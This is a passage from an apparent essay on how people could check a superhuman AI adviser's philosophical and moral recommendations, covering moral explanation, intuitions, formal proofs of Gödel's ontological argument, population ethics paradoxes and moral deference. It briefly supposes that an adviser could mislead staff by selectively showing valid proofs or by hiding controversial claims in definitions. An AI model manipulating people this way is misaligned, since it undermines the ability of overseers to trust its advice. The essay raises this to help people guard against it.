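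Harman might object that we should hold the act fixed and suppose that burning a cat for fun is not wrong. The passer-by would then have condemned it anyway. Sturgeon accepts this but says physics has the same problem. If vapour trails did not indicate protons, the physicist would still have thought "There goes a proton" when he saw a trail. Moral facts, like protons, pass the test if and only if we trust our background theories.

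Harman replied in 1986 that passing the test is not enough. Suppose a car skids off a road at 80 km/h where the speed limit is 50. If the driver had obeyed the law, the car would have been going more slowly and stayed on the road. But the skid was caused by the car's speed, not by the fact that the speed was illegal. In the same way, the cat's suffering and the passer-by's upbringing might produce the judgement by themselves. Harman wanted a believable account of how the wrongness contributes anything more.

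Sturgeon thought that this demand would rule out too much. When boiling water cracks a glass, particular molecules break it by hitting it hard enough, but we still say that the heat cracked it. Some philosophers defend saying this because the heat guarantees that some molecules will hit hard enough. The wrongness of an act might likewise guarantee that it has some feature, such as cruelty, that makes people condemn it. This would make moral explanations legitimate without showing that moral facts exist. Neil Sinclair argues that we cannot use such explanations to decide between expressivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes, and its rivals.

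### What the dispute means for checking

Neither side has shown whether there are moral facts. Harman's argument gives a reason to doubt them, but he did not conclude that morality is an illusion. His later paper *Moral relativism is moral realism* compares moralities to languages, which are real even though they differ from one society to another. Sturgeon's reply shows that people who already trust their moral views can consistently use moral facts in explanations, but the foundation needs a way to find out whether those views are right.

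In *Moral Explanations and Ethical Naturalism*, Viggiano (2007) describes a disagreement that shows how hard it is to test moral claims by observation. Suppose Ann thinks torturing cats is wrong and Bob does not. When Ann points out that the cat is suffering, Bob agrees but says that only human suffering matters. They expect to observe the same things, including the cat's cries and Ann's horror, so nothing that happens to the cat could support her view over his.

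Someone who doubts that vapour trails indicate protons is in a weaker position than Bob. A magnetic field bends a proton's path in the opposite direction from an electron's, and physicists can repeat the test with other detectors. The doubter would have to explain why all these results agree. Viggiano attributes the difference to cause and effect. The proton causes the trail, so the trail can reveal a proton that nobody sees. If Ann is right, the cat's suffering makes the act wrong rather than resulting from its wrongness, and someone who denies that the suffering makes the act wrong will not accept it as evidence.

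Sturgeon's comparison with physics is more successful against an earlier objection that moral principles predict nothing observable. A scientific principle also predicts nothing without auxiliary assumptions. Suppose we combine two moral claims: an act is wrong only if some alternative would have produced more happiness, and breaking a promise is always wrong. Together they imply that breaking a promise never produces the most happiness. If we find a case where it did, at least one of the claims is false.

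This does test the combination. But while blood tests could help to explain a failed drug trial, no measurement can show which of the two moral claims to give up. To choose, we would have to consult our other moral beliefs, and someone with different beliefs might choose differently.

### Fitting principles to judgements

Philosophers usually test moral principles against judgements about particular cases, and adjust both until they cohere. John Rawls named this method reflective equilibrium in 1971, and it is the closest ethics comes to fitting a theory to data.

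Harman considers the principle that if you can save either five people or one, you should save the five. He first imagines an emergency room where a doctor can save one badly injured patient or five others. Saving the five seems right, which supports the principle. He then imagines five patients who each need a different organ, and a healthy man in hospital for routine tests. The doctor could save the five by cutting him up. Almost everyone thinks this would be wrong, which counts against the principle.

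We could restrict the principle so that it requires saving the greater number unless doing so requires killing someone. But suppose a runaway trolley is about to hit five people, and you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people think you may divert it, but the restricted principle forbids this. We have to change the principle again or decide that the judgement about the trolley is mistaken. Scientists face a similar choice when one measurement doesn't fit an otherwise successful theory.

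The foundation's staff could use this method on the happy-people principle. The principle implies that if a couple could have a happy child and choose not to, they leave the world worse than it could have been, other things being equal. This gives staff a reason to reject the principle if they find the implication absurd, but not if they find it plausible. The result depends on what they thought beforehand, so the method is not an external check.

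Checking a principle against judgments about particular cases can still expose mistakes. If a staff member accepts the principle but rejects what it implies, at least one of her views is wrong, and people can see this whatever their own moral views are. But they can't tell from the inconsistency which view is wrong. The staff should also be careful if the adviser chooses the cases, since a system that understood their intuitions well could perhaps lead them to either accept or reject the principle.

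### Can people calibrate their intuitions?

We normally check an instrument against something we can measure in another way. People could check Galileo's telescope by pointing it at distant buildings and then walking over to look at them. The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in 1998 that nobody can do this with philosophical intuitions. To check our intuition about Room 306, we would need another way to learn whether the doctor would be acting wrongly, and if we had one, we would not need the intuition.

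Pust argues that Sturgeon's test doesn't solve this problem. We could imagine the children doing something harmless to the cat, but the description of Room 306 fixes what the doctor does, and if we change it we are judging a different act. If Room 306 really is a case of wrongdoing, then to keep the description and suppose that the act is permissible is to suppose something impossible, because acts that are alike in every other way must also be alike morally. In the standard logic of such suppositions, any "if" statement that starts from something impossible is automatically true. Every necessary truth would therefore pass Sturgeon's test for every judgement, and by that test the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 would help to explain why we condemn the doctor.

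Defenders of intuition can reply that perception has the same problem. We check one observation only by making others, and nobody can check perception as a whole without relying on it. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Epistemology, Moral*, makes this point about every field of knowledge. Physicists justify theories about the physical world with observations of it, and mathematicians rely on mathematical claims. If this circularity ruled out knowledge, it would rule out physics as well as ethics.

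The reply shows that we can't dismiss ethics just because moral beliefs rest on other moral beliefs. But perceptions can conflict in more ways than intuitions can. A straight stick in water looks bent but feels straight. Sight and touch work through different organs, so it is informative when they agree. A person's intuitions about the doctor and the trolley may come from a single moral outlook, so their agreement may show only that the outlook is consistent.

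Different people's perceptions also tend to agree. Strangers who count the chairs in a room will nearly always get the same number, whatever number they hoped for. By contrast, Sayre-McCord observes that almost any moral conviction one person finds obvious will seem misguided to someone else. Scientists can also explain how light reaches the eye and predict when sight will mislead us, as it does with the stick. We have no comparable account of how people detect wrongness, as Harman pointed out. Someone who doubted all perception could reject this evidence too, because it all comes from perception. But the senses, the strangers and the science of vision could have contradicted one another, and they mostly don't.

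Moral intuitions have some checks of this kind, so they are not all equally doubtful. If people judge the trolley case differently depending on whether they have just heard about Room 306, at least one of their judgements is wrong. An intuition that stays the same whatever order people hear the cases in, and that people from very different societies share, has survived tests it could have failed. The judgement that it is wrong to burn a cat for fun probably does better on such tests than any judgement about creating happy people. However, evolution may have given people everywhere the same intuition whether or not it is true.

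Pust defends intuitions differently, by arguing that Harman's argument undermines itself. The argument needs a principle about when beliefs are justified, and philosophers can support such a principle only by appealing to intuitions about justified belief. The principle does not seem to help explain why anyone makes the judgements they make, so by its own standard nobody is justified in believing it. If Pust is right, people can be justified in trusting their intuitions without calibrating them. But someone whose moral intuitions were badly wrong could use the same defence, so it does not help people find out which intuitions are true.

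### Experiments in living

Mill suggested another source of evidence in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that people should be free to try different "experiments of living" so that everyone could learn from experience which ways of life were worthwhile. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson developed this idea in a 1991 paper on Mill's own life. Mill's father had brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's view that pleasure is the only good and that one pleasure is better than another only if there is more of it. Mill was supposed to find happiness in working for everyone's happiness. In 1826, aged 20, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once. He realised that he would not, and he sank into a depression. Reading Wordsworth's poetry later helped him recover.

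Anderson treats Mill's experience as evidence against Bentham's theory. Mill had been educated to live as the theory recommended, and he did, but the life did not satisfy him. The theory also had trouble explaining why poetry helped him so much. Mill came to believe that some pleasures are better in kind than others, which explained his experience better.

Mill's crisis is more like a scientific test than the passer-by's reaction to the cat is. The passer-by's moral outlook led him to expect that cruelty would horrify him, whereas Mill's led him to expect happiness, which he could not produce by deciding that the theory was true. The crisis is still weak evidence, because it concerns one person, and overwork or a lack of affection in childhood could also have caused it. A larger experiment could account for those other possible causes.

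We would still have to evaluate the outcome of a larger experiment. Mill's unhappiness counts against a way of life only if a good life has to satisfy the person who lives it. Someone who thinks a good life consists of obeying God could accept every fact about Mill's depression and conclude that happiness was the wrong thing to look for. Sayre-McCord traces this problem to David Hume, who argued that we cannot infer how things ought to be from how they are without adding a moral principle.

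The same thing happens in experiments on whole societies, such as the abolition of slavery in the British Empire, which Anderson discussed in later work. Slavery's defenders had predicted that freed people would not work without compulsion, and emancipation tested that prediction. In Jamaica, sugar production fell, partly because many freed people left the plantations to farm their own land. A planter and one of these new farmers could agree about how much sugar the island produced, yet the planter could call the experiment a failure while the farmer called it a success.

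A reader commenting in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought argues that evidence can make even an unverifiable claim more or less probable, and that moral progress usually happens this way. The reader compares ethics with the claim that stars still exist beyond the edge of the visible universe. Evidence can change moral views by correcting the factual beliefs behind them. People who favoured slavery because they believed that the enslaved were incapable of governing themselves had reason to change their minds when they saw free communities do so. But a conclusion about what people ought to do also needs a moral premise, whereas the claim about the stars follows from tested physics.

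Experiments in living can still be useful to people who share such a premise. If the adviser proposed a new way to organise work and said that people would find it more fulfilling, the foundation could let volunteers try it and ask them a few years later whether they did. The foundation could not test the happy-people principle this way. Even if it somehow brought a thousand more people into existence and they all led happy lives, supporters and opponents of the principle would agree that the people were happy but disagree about whether their existence made the world better.

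### Splitting up a recommendation about hens

Most moral advice combines claims that people can test with claims that they can't. Suppose the adviser tells the foundation to spend $1 million on a campaign against keeping laying hens in cages, instead of on treating people who are in severe pain. Its case might rest on these premises:

1. The campaign would move 100,000 hens from cages to barns for a year.
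2. The same money would free 100 people from severe pain for a year.
3. Hens suffer in cages, and they suffer much less in barns.
4. Sparing a hen a year in a cage is worth more than a thousandth as much as sparing a person a year of severe pain.

The foundation could test the first premise by running the campaign in randomly chosen regions and comparing them with the rest. A medical trial could test the second. Researchers can test part of the third by counting injuries, measuring stress hormones, and seeing how hard hens will push against a weighted door to reach a nest. It is harder to find out whether hens feel anything, because a hen that suffered and a hen that merely reacted might behave the same way.

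The fourth premise is moral, and no trial can test it directly. The figure of a thousandth comes from the first two premises, which give the foundation a choice between 100 people and 100,000 hens. If a trial showed that the campaign would move only 1,000 hens, each hen would have to count for more than a tenth as much as a person for the advice to hold, and many people who accepted the original advice would reject it. If the campaign moved no hens, the advice would fail however much hens matter. The staff can therefore refute moral advice by testing its factual premises, but they can't establish it that way.

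Splitting up the advice also helps people who disagree. In Viggiano's version of the cat dispute, one person argues that torturing animals makes people less sensitive to human pain. Someone who cares only about humans can't ignore this claim, and the two can find out whether it is true. Observation can settle their practical disagreement because they share the moral premise that callousness towards humans is bad.

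The foundation should ask the adviser to state its moral premises separately, because ordinary words can conceal them. The claim that the campaign is "more cost-effective", for example, assumes some way of comparing hens with people. If the adviser instead says "more cost-effective if a hen counts for more than a thousandth as much as a person", the staff can check the arithmetic and the factual claims and decide for themselves how much hens count. They may decide wrongly, but they will know which part of the advice they couldn't check.

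### Whether the present is special

Metaphysical claims can be even further from observation. Presentists hold that only the present exists. On their view, dinosaurs used to exist but no longer exist in any sense. Eternalists hold that past, present and future things are equally real, just as things in other places are as real as things here. They think "now" refers to the time at which someone is speaking, much as "here" refers to the place.

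Eternalists can explain the most natural evidence for presentism, which is that time seems to pass. At each moment, your brain contains memories of earlier moments and none of later ones, so each moment seems to be the latest. If both theories predict that time will seem to pass, the feeling doesn't favour either of them. Pust reports that Alvin Goldman, whose work on experts came up earlier, extended Harman's kind of argument to metaphysics and suggested that cognitive science might explain our sense that time flows. Pust calls Goldman's explanations schematic and speculative. He also doubts that Sturgeon's reply, even if it worked for moral facts, would carry over easily to other philosophical facts.

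Physics does put some pressure on presentism. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, people who are moving relative to each other disagree about which distant events are happening now. Suppose you are standing still and a friend walks past you at 5 km/h towards the Andromeda galaxy, which is about 2.5 million light years away. To find out how far apart your versions of "now" are in Andromeda, we multiply the distance in light years by your friend's speed as a fraction of the speed of light:

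```
2,500,000 years × (5 km/h ÷ 1,080,000,000 km/h) ≈ 0.012 years ≈ 4 days
```

An event in Andromeda that is happening now in your friend's reference frame is still about four days in the future in yours. Both frames are equally valid under relativity, but if only the present exists, at most one of you can be right about what exists there.

Presentists can respond by adding to the physics the claim that one way of dividing events into past, present and future is correct, although no experiment can reveal which. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz developed a theory of this kind. Like some interpretations of quantum mechanics, his theory and special relativity make the same predictions, so no measurement of light or clocks can show that the presentist is wrong.

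### What simplicity can do

Most physicists prefer Einstein's version because it is simpler, and philosophers often appeal to simplicity when observation can't decide. In science there is a good reason why simplicity is often a sign of truth. Suppose a simple theory predicts one particular result, while a more complicated theory makes ten results equally likely, including that one. If the predicted result occurs, it favours the simple theory by 1 / 0.1, or 10 to 1, because the simple theory ruled out the other nine results and the complicated theory didn't.

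This reason doesn't apply to empirically equivalent theories, because they give every possible result the same probability. Simplicity can then affect only how plausible we think each theory is before we consider the evidence. That is sometimes enough to reject a theory, such as the theory that stars vanish at the edge of the visible universe.

Eternalists can claim that their theory of time is simpler because it doesn't need an undetectable fact about which events are really happening now, while presentists can claim that theirs is simpler because it doesn't require dinosaurs or people who will be born in 2200 to exist. To choose between the theories by simplicity, we would have to know whether it is worse to add an undetectable fact to physics or an enormous number of past and future things to the world. Scientists have often done well by avoiding undetectable facts, which favours eternalism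 to some extent. But presentists can answer that those successes came from choosing between physical theories and show little about whether the past exists.

Explanatory power doesn't settle the dispute between eternalists and presentists either. Eternalists can easily explain why it is true that dinosaurs once existed, because they think the dinosaurs exist at an earlier time. Presentists have to find something that exists now to make it true, or deny that anything needs to. But presentists can easily explain why people feel relieved when a painful operation is over, because they think the pain no longer exists. Eternalists have to say that the pain is just as real, and that people care less about it because they can't change the past or because they evolved to. Philosophers disagree about which of these explanations is better, and nobody has a way to find out who is judging badly.

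A superhuman adviser could still make progress that people could check. It might show that one of the theories contradicts itself, or design an experiment that identifies a single correct "now" for the whole universe. Such an experiment would remove the main objection from physics to presentism, the view that only the present exists. It would not show that presentism is true, because an eternalist could accept the result and still hold that past and future things are as real as present ones.

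## What formal proof can settle in philosophy

If an AI adviser writes a philosophical argument in a formal language, a kernel can check each step as it does for a theorem about primes. An argument that passes is valid, meaning its conclusion must be true if its premises are. This is an external check, since even people who reject the conclusion have to accept that it follows from the premises. But the kernel doesn't test the premises, and philosophers disagree about premises at least as often as about what follows from them.

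### Gödel's argument for God

In spring 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel showed a colleague, Dana Scott, a short argument that God exists. He asked Scott to keep it confidential, but Scott soon presented a slightly modified version in a seminar, as Benzmüller and Scott recall in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (2025). The argument has one undefined term, "positive", which applies to properties. A being is Godlike if it has every positive property. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an essay by the computer scientist Christoph Benzmüller, gives Scott's axioms in English, roughly as follows:

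1. For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
2. Any property that a positive property necessarily entails is also positive.
3. Being Godlike is positive.
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

An essence of a thing is a property it has that necessarily entails all its other properties. A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, something in every possible world has that essence.

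The proof first shows that any positive property could belong to something. If nothing could have a property, that property would entail every property, including its own negation. If the property were positive, its negation would be positive too, which axiom 1 forbids. Since being Godlike is positive, a Godlike being is possible. We can also show from axioms 1 and 4 that being Godlike is an essence of any Godlike being. Such a being would have necessary existence, so every possible world, including ours, would contain something Godlike.

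Benzmüller and the logician Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo encoded the argument for automated theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs on their own. They represented each statement as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "Necessarily p" is true in a world if p is true in every world that is possible from that world. The provers confirmed every step of Scott's version, and another program found a simple model in which all its axioms are true, which shows that they are consistent.

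Gödel's own version of his ontological argument turned out to be inconsistent. His manuscript left out the requirement that a thing have its own essence. As Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta explain in *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019), an impossible property, such as being different from oneself, then counts as an essence of everything, because it entails every property. A thing could necessarily exist only if something in every possible world were different from itself, so nothing could necessarily exist. This contradicts two claims in the argument, that necessary existence is a positive property and that every positive property is possible.

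Philosophers had discussed Gödel's ontological argument since the early 1970s without noticing the contradiction in it. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that the prover Leo-II found it in 2013, and that they needed a long time to understand its proof. This is a small example of superhuman advice in metaphysics that people could check without trusting the program.

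### What the verified version shows about God

The provers also confirmed the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel's earlier finding that Scott's axioms imply that everything true is necessarily true. Suppose you drank coffee this morning. A Godlike being then has the property of being such that you drank coffee this morning. Since being Godlike is its essence, being Godlike entails that property, and every possible world contains a Godlike being. So you could not have skipped the coffee. Many people would reject at least one axiom to avoid this result. Later versions by C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting avoid it, but Anderson's allows more than one Godlike being.

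The axioms also leave open what "positive" means. In a world that contains a pebble and could not have been otherwise, we could call a property positive exactly when the pebble has it. All five axioms would then be true, and the pebble would be the only Godlike being. To reach a conclusion about God, we need a further premise that positive properties are something like perfections, and a reason to believe that perfections obey the axioms.

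*Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (Benzmüller, 2026) includes a version of the argument that reverses the assumptions about positive properties and derives the necessary existence of an evil being. A proof assistant's kernel accepts both this proof and the original.

Experiments with the provers have made the disputed premises easier to see. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a simpler version with three premises: being different from oneself is not positive, any property that a positive property entails is positive, and being Godlike is positive. If nothing were Godlike, being Godlike would entail every property, including being different from oneself. Being different from oneself would then be positive, which contradicts the first premise, so something is Godlike. An atheist who accepts the first two premises has to deny that being Godlike is positive,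 and the proof gives her no reason to accept that premise.

Formal work can still remove some objections. Philosophers had debated whether Gödel's conclusion depends on a strong logic of possibility and necessity. Benzmüller reports which assumptions each proof uses, and Scott's main result needs only one assumption about how possible worlds are related: if world v is possible from world w, then w is possible from v. A critic who objects only to the stronger logic therefore needs a different objection.

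### A paradox about abstract objects

Formalisation can also reveal faults in a whole philosophical theory. The philosopher Edward Zalta's theory of abstract objects, which he has developed over decades, distinguishes two ways of having a property. Allan Pinkerton, a real detective, exemplifies being a detective, while Sherlock Holmes only encodes it, because being a detective is part of the character. According to the theory, for any group of properties we can describe, there is an abstract object that encodes exactly those.

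This principle can lead to a contradiction. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one doesn't exemplify, and let Kay be the abstract object that encodes K and nothing else. If Kay exemplifies K, then it encodes a property that it doesn't exemplify. The only property it encodes is K, so it doesn't exemplify K. If Kay doesn't exemplify K, then K is a property that it encodes but doesn't exemplify, so it does exemplify K.

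Philosophers knew about this paradox, and Zalta's rules prevented anyone from defining K directly. But Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2017) report in *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory* that the rules did not apply to formulas inside a phrase of the form "the thing such that…", so someone could use such a phrase to define a property equivalent to K. The team found this gap while encoding the theory in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant similar to Lean. They could not confirm that a basic rule held for these phrases, and when they assumed it did, they derived a contradiction.

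Zalta revised the theory so that people can write the expressions that led to the paradox, but some of them don't refer to any property. The revision blocks this route to the paradox without losing any important theorems, but it doesn't show that abstract objects exist. Someone who thinks Sherlock Holmes is nothing at all can accept every result of the formalisation and still reject the theory.

### Gewirth's argument for a moral principle

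The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued in 1978 that anyone who acts for a purpose has to accept the moral principle that they should respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own. In outline, he argued that you act for purposes you consider good and need freedom and well-being to achieve them, so you must claim a right to both. Your only reason for claiming that right is that you act for purposes, so you must grant it to everyone else who does.

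Gewirth held that anyone who denies his Principle of Generic Consistency contradicts themselves. *Safety without alignment* (2023) takes this to mean that the principle would bind a human-level AI system as well as people. David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller have formalised Gewirth's argument in Isabelle/HOL, using a logic that can express obligations. Automated provers revealed hidden problems in the argument, according to *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019). *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes the problems as minor and says the provers helped fix them.

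The most controversial step in Gewirth's argument is from needing freedom to claiming a right to it. A chess player may need her opponent to make a mistake, but she doesn't think her opponent owes her one. A defender can reply that freedom is different because we need it for every purpose. The formalisation makes it easier to see where the argument relies on this step, and a kernel can confirm what follows if we accept it. But someone who rejects the step doesn't contradict themselves unless it is a truth of logic, which critics dispute.

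Formal proof also leaves open which theory to choose. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) encodes part of Kant's ethics, including the example of someone who falsely promises to repay a loan. If Kant's theory and Gewirth's disagreed about a case, a kernel could confirm what each implied, but people would still have to decide which theory to believe.

### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Proofs can be more useful when they show that several attractive views conflict. Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox is a well-known example in population ethics. It compares three populations, in which everyone has a life worth living:

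| Population | People | Welfare of each person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 100 |
| A+ | 1 million, plus another 1 million | 100 for the original million, 50 for the others |
| B | 2 million | 80 |

Each of the following conditions seems plausible:

- Quality: A is better than B, because people in A have much better lives.
- Mere addition: A+ is at least as good as A, because it only adds people with good lives.
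- Equality: B is better than A+, because it has more welfare in total and shares it equally.
- Transitivity: if X is better than Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is better than Z.

Equality implies that B is better than A+, and Mere addition implies that A+ is at least as good as A. Transitivity then implies that B is better than A, but Quality implies that A is better than B, so at least one of the four conditions is false.

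We could give up Quality, as total utilitarians do, since B contains 160 million units of welfare and A only 100 million. But if we repeat the reasoning 20 times, each time doubling the population and cutting everyone's welfare by a fifth, we end up preferring about a trillion people, each with a welfare of about 1. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion.

People who judge populations by average welfare reject Mere addition, because the average falls from 100 in A to 75 in A+. They have to say that A+ is worse than A, even though nobody in A loses anything and the extra people are glad to be alive. Rejecting Equality means denying that B is better than A+, even though B has a higher total and everyone in it is equally well off.

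The philosopher Larry Temkin and others have suggested giving up Transitivity. Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, used Isabelle/HOL to investigate how much of it we would have to give up. They confirmed that the other conditions conflict with Transitivity but are consistent without it. They also found that we could keep acyclicity, a weaker condition that forbids circles in which each option is better than the next. If A is better than B, and B is better than A+, there is no such circle as long as A+ is exactly as good as A, because A+ is then not better than A.

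The problem with that escape is that someone who holds these views in a world like A+ would pay a little to move to B and then a little more to move to A. Since she considers A and A+ equally good, she would have no objection to moving back to A+ for free, where she could start paying again. Parent and Benzmüller also found that some other ways of weakening Transitivity don't avoid the paradox, and that whether one of them does depends on how we define the best option. They leave it to philosophers to judge whether their results make the repugnant conclusion more or less attractive.

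The paradox limits how confident we can be in the four conditions together. Suppose a member of the foundation's staff is 90% confident in each. Her probabilities add up to 3.6, but they should add up to no more than 3, because at most three of the conditions can be true. She has to lower her average confidence to 75% or less. The proof doesn't settle whether she should lower all four probabilities equally or reject the condition she trusted least.

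The happy-people principle, that creating happy people makes the world better, implies Mere addition. If the adviser recommends the principle, the staff can ask whether it rejects Quality, Equality or Transitivity. If it accepts all three, it has contradicted itself. However, a superhuman adviser would probably avoid such an obvious contradiction, and an adviser with consistent but false moral views would avoid it just as easily, so passing the test is weak evidence that the adviser is right. The staff learn more by finding out what else they would have to believe if they accepted the principle.

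### How AI could find more of these results

The proof of the mere addition paradox takes a few lines. The difficult part was finding conditions that people cared about and that turned out to conflict. AI systems may be well suited to this work, since they can try many combinations and a kernel can reject invalid proofs. This could make AI useful in moral philosophy even if it had poor judgement about which premises to accept.

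The evidence so far mostly concerns arguments that people had already developed. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an important result in decision theory. If someone's preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms, the theorem lets us describe that person as maximising expected utility. Philosophers still dispute whether a rational person's preferences have to satisfy those axioms.

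For the 2026 study of Gödel's argument, Benzmüller used Claude to help write the Lean proofs. A program compared the formal statements with the earlier Isabelle versions, and Lean's kernel checked the proofs, so he did not rely on Claude's accuracy. The study also turned the steps of the argument into 294 theorems for automated provers. Five provers and a related program together proved 227 of them within ten seconds each. They proved none of the 45 further statements that the original study had refuted or left open. A companion article has since settled the ten open statements, with proofs that both Isabelle and Lean accept.

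Judging whether a result matters is much harder to automate. Suppose the foundation's staff hope to avoid the mere addition paradox by dividing their confidence between several moral theories and combining the theories' verdicts. An AI system could prove that if the combined verdicts satisfy Transitivity, they must still violate one of the other three conditions. The proof would be valid, but it would add almost nothing to the original theorem. An AI system might also put a controversial claim into a definition, so that the conclusion followed trivially.

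The adviser could also mislead people with valid proofs. It might find thousands of conflicts and show the staff only those that made the happy-people principle look unavoidable. The staff could protect themselves by asking other systems for the best proofs against the principle, and by deciding how plausible each condition is before learning what it implies.

### Choosing premises in mathematics

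Both mathematical and philosophical proofs show that a conclusion follows from certain premises. Mathematicians usually want to know what follows from axioms that almost everyone accepts, so a proof settles the question. But philosophers are usually asking which premises to accept, and a valid proof can be a reason either to accept its conclusion or to reject one of its premises.

Mathematicians sometimes have to choose premises as well. In 1874 Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers (all the points on a continuous line) than whole numbers, although there are infinitely many of both. The continuum hypothesis is that no infinite set has a size between the two. In 1938 Gödel showed that nobody can disprove it from the standard axioms of set theory, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that nobody can prove it from them either, as long as those axioms are consistent. This limit applies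 to a superhuman adviser too, so it would have to persuade people to accept a new axiom to settle the question.

Gödel suggested in 1947 that mathematicians could judge a new axiom by its fruitfulness, even if the axiom was not obvious. He thought that if an axiom solved enough problems, and had enough consequences that mathematicians could verify without it, they should accept it much as they accept a well-established physical theory.

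Work on infinite games gives an example. Two players take turns choosing whole numbers forever, and a rule fixed in advance determines who wins. In 1970 Donald Martin assumed an axiom about extremely large infinite sets and proved that, for a wide class of rules, one player has a winning strategy. In 1975 he proved the same result for an important part of that class using only the standard axioms. If he had instead found a game in that part of the class where neither player has a winning strategy, the axiom he assumed in 1970 would have been false.

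A sceptic can object that this shows only that the axiom is useful, or that some of its consequences are true. The problem is worse for the continuum hypothesis because fruitful axioms disagree about it. The axiom that every set is constructible, meaning that we can build it in stages from simpler sets, implies that the hypothesis is true and settles many other questions. Martin's maximum, another axiom that settles many questions, implies that the hypothesis is false. Calculation can't decide between the hypothesis and its negation, because adding either one to the standard axioms doesn't let us prove any new statements about whole numbers. The logician Solomon Feferman doubted that the question has a definite answer.

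Gödel could reply that future axioms may decide between the rivals, and that set theorists already have reasons to prefer some axioms to others. Many reject the axiom of constructibility because it rules out large sets that have proved useful. But their reason relies on a judgement about what a good theory of sets should include, and philosophers make the same kind of judgement when they choose between theories of time.

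### If an AI system recommended a new axiom

Suppose the adviser recommended a new axiom that settled the continuum hypothesis. Mathematicians could ask for machine-checked proofs of its consequences and have several systems search for a contradiction, but a failed search would not prove the axiom consistent. Sometimes they could prove that adding the axiom would not create a contradiction if the standard axioms were consistent, as Gödel did for the continuum hypothesis, but they can't do this for the strongest axioms about large sets.

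They could also ask the adviser to use the axiom to predict answers to open questions that the standard axioms might settle, and then look for proofs from the standard axioms alone. A refuted prediction would show that the axiom was false, assuming the standard axioms were true. A hundred confirmed predictions would be good evidence that the axiom was reliable on questions of that kind, but not that it was better than a rival that made the same predictions.

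Mathematicians could also use the axiom without accepting it, by treating as conditional every theorem that Lean lists as depending on it. If they later rejected the axiom, they would know which theorems to re-examine.

The foundation could treat the happy-people principle in much the same way, by working out its consequences, searching for contradictions and recording which recommendations depend on it. But a new axiom in mathematics may have consequences that people can prove without it. The staff can usually check the implications of the happy-people principle only against their moral judgements.

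## Whether a layperson can recognise a moral expert, human or AI

If the foundation's staff can't test the happy-people principle itself, they could try to find out whether the adviser is good at answering moral questions. People do this constantly outside ethics. Most patients can't check a diagnosis, but they can find out whether a doctor is qualified and how her other patients have done. A moral expert here is someone whose moral judgements are much more likely to be true than most people's. The staff need a way to recognise one without already knowing the right answers.

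### McGrath's puzzle

Many people think there is something odd about accepting a moral claim on an expert's word, even if moral experts exist. Sarah McGrath presented this as a puzzle in *Skepticism about moral expertise as a puzzle for moral realism* (2011). Cory Davia and Michele Palmira illustrate it with two cases in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*. Luc asks someone who knows a lot about geography where Tartu is, and believes her when she says it is in Estonia. John believes that eating meat is permissible only because Stephanie, whom he regards as a moral expert, told him so. Nobody would criticise Luc, but John seems to have done something questionable.

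Moral realists, who think there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, struggle to explain the difference. If some of these facts are hard to discover, some people are presumably better than others at discovering them. McGrath argues that relying on those people should then seem no stranger than relying on a geographer. Philosophers who think moral judgements only express feelings can explain the difference more easily, by saying that Stephanie has no fact to report.

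The puzzle concerns pure moral deference, which means accepting a moral claim solely on the word of someone who has no advantage in non-moral facts or freedom from bias. Most reliance on moral advice isn't pure. If John wants to give to whichever charity saves the most lives per dollar, he can ask Stephanie which one that is, because she works with charities. If a disruptive student has annoyed him all term, he can ask her what grade the student's paper deserves, because she will judge it more fairly. Neither request seems odd. But suppose John defers purely. He slaps a colleague for misreading his question at a seminar, and his only defence is that Stephanie told him slapping was permissible there. Hardly anyone would accept that excuse.

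*Why don't we trust moral testimony?* (Andow, 2019) tests whether ordinary people share the philosophers' suspicion. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports that participants in such experiments generally do.

Davia and Palmira argue that controversy alone doesn't explain why John's belief about meat seems questionable. It would also be odd to believe that torturing babies is wrong just because a friend said so, even though nobody disputes that it's wrong. They accept that deference about religion or politics can look suspicious too, so the reaction isn't unique to ethics.

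### Equals and understanding

Davia and Palmira explain the suspicion by pointing out that pure moral deference is deference to an equal. Two people are epistemic peers on a question if they know the relevant evidence and arguments equally well and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. Once we stipulate that Stephanie has no advantage in facts or fairness, she looks like John's peer, and it is unreasonable to drop your own view entirely for a peer's. Even philosophers who give peers' views a lot of weight recommend something like splitting the difference. If John is 30% confident that eating meat is permissible and Stephanie is 90% confident, he should move to about 60%, not 90%.

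A realist might object that Stephanie could grasp the moral facts better than John, in which case she isn't his peer. Davia and Palmira answer that nobody can use this possibility to argue against moral realism, since it assumes that there are moral facts. This reply protects realism from the puzzle, but it doesn't show that John and Stephanie are peers, and Davia and Palmira allow that moral experts may exist.

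McGrath's own explanation is that we want to understand why an act is right as well as know that it is. She describes an ideal of "doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right", and someone who acts on another person's word falls short of it. John can't explain what makes eating meat permissible, so he may not know what to think about eating octopus or lab-grown meat. Luc, by contrast, loses very little by not knowing why Tartu is in Estonia.

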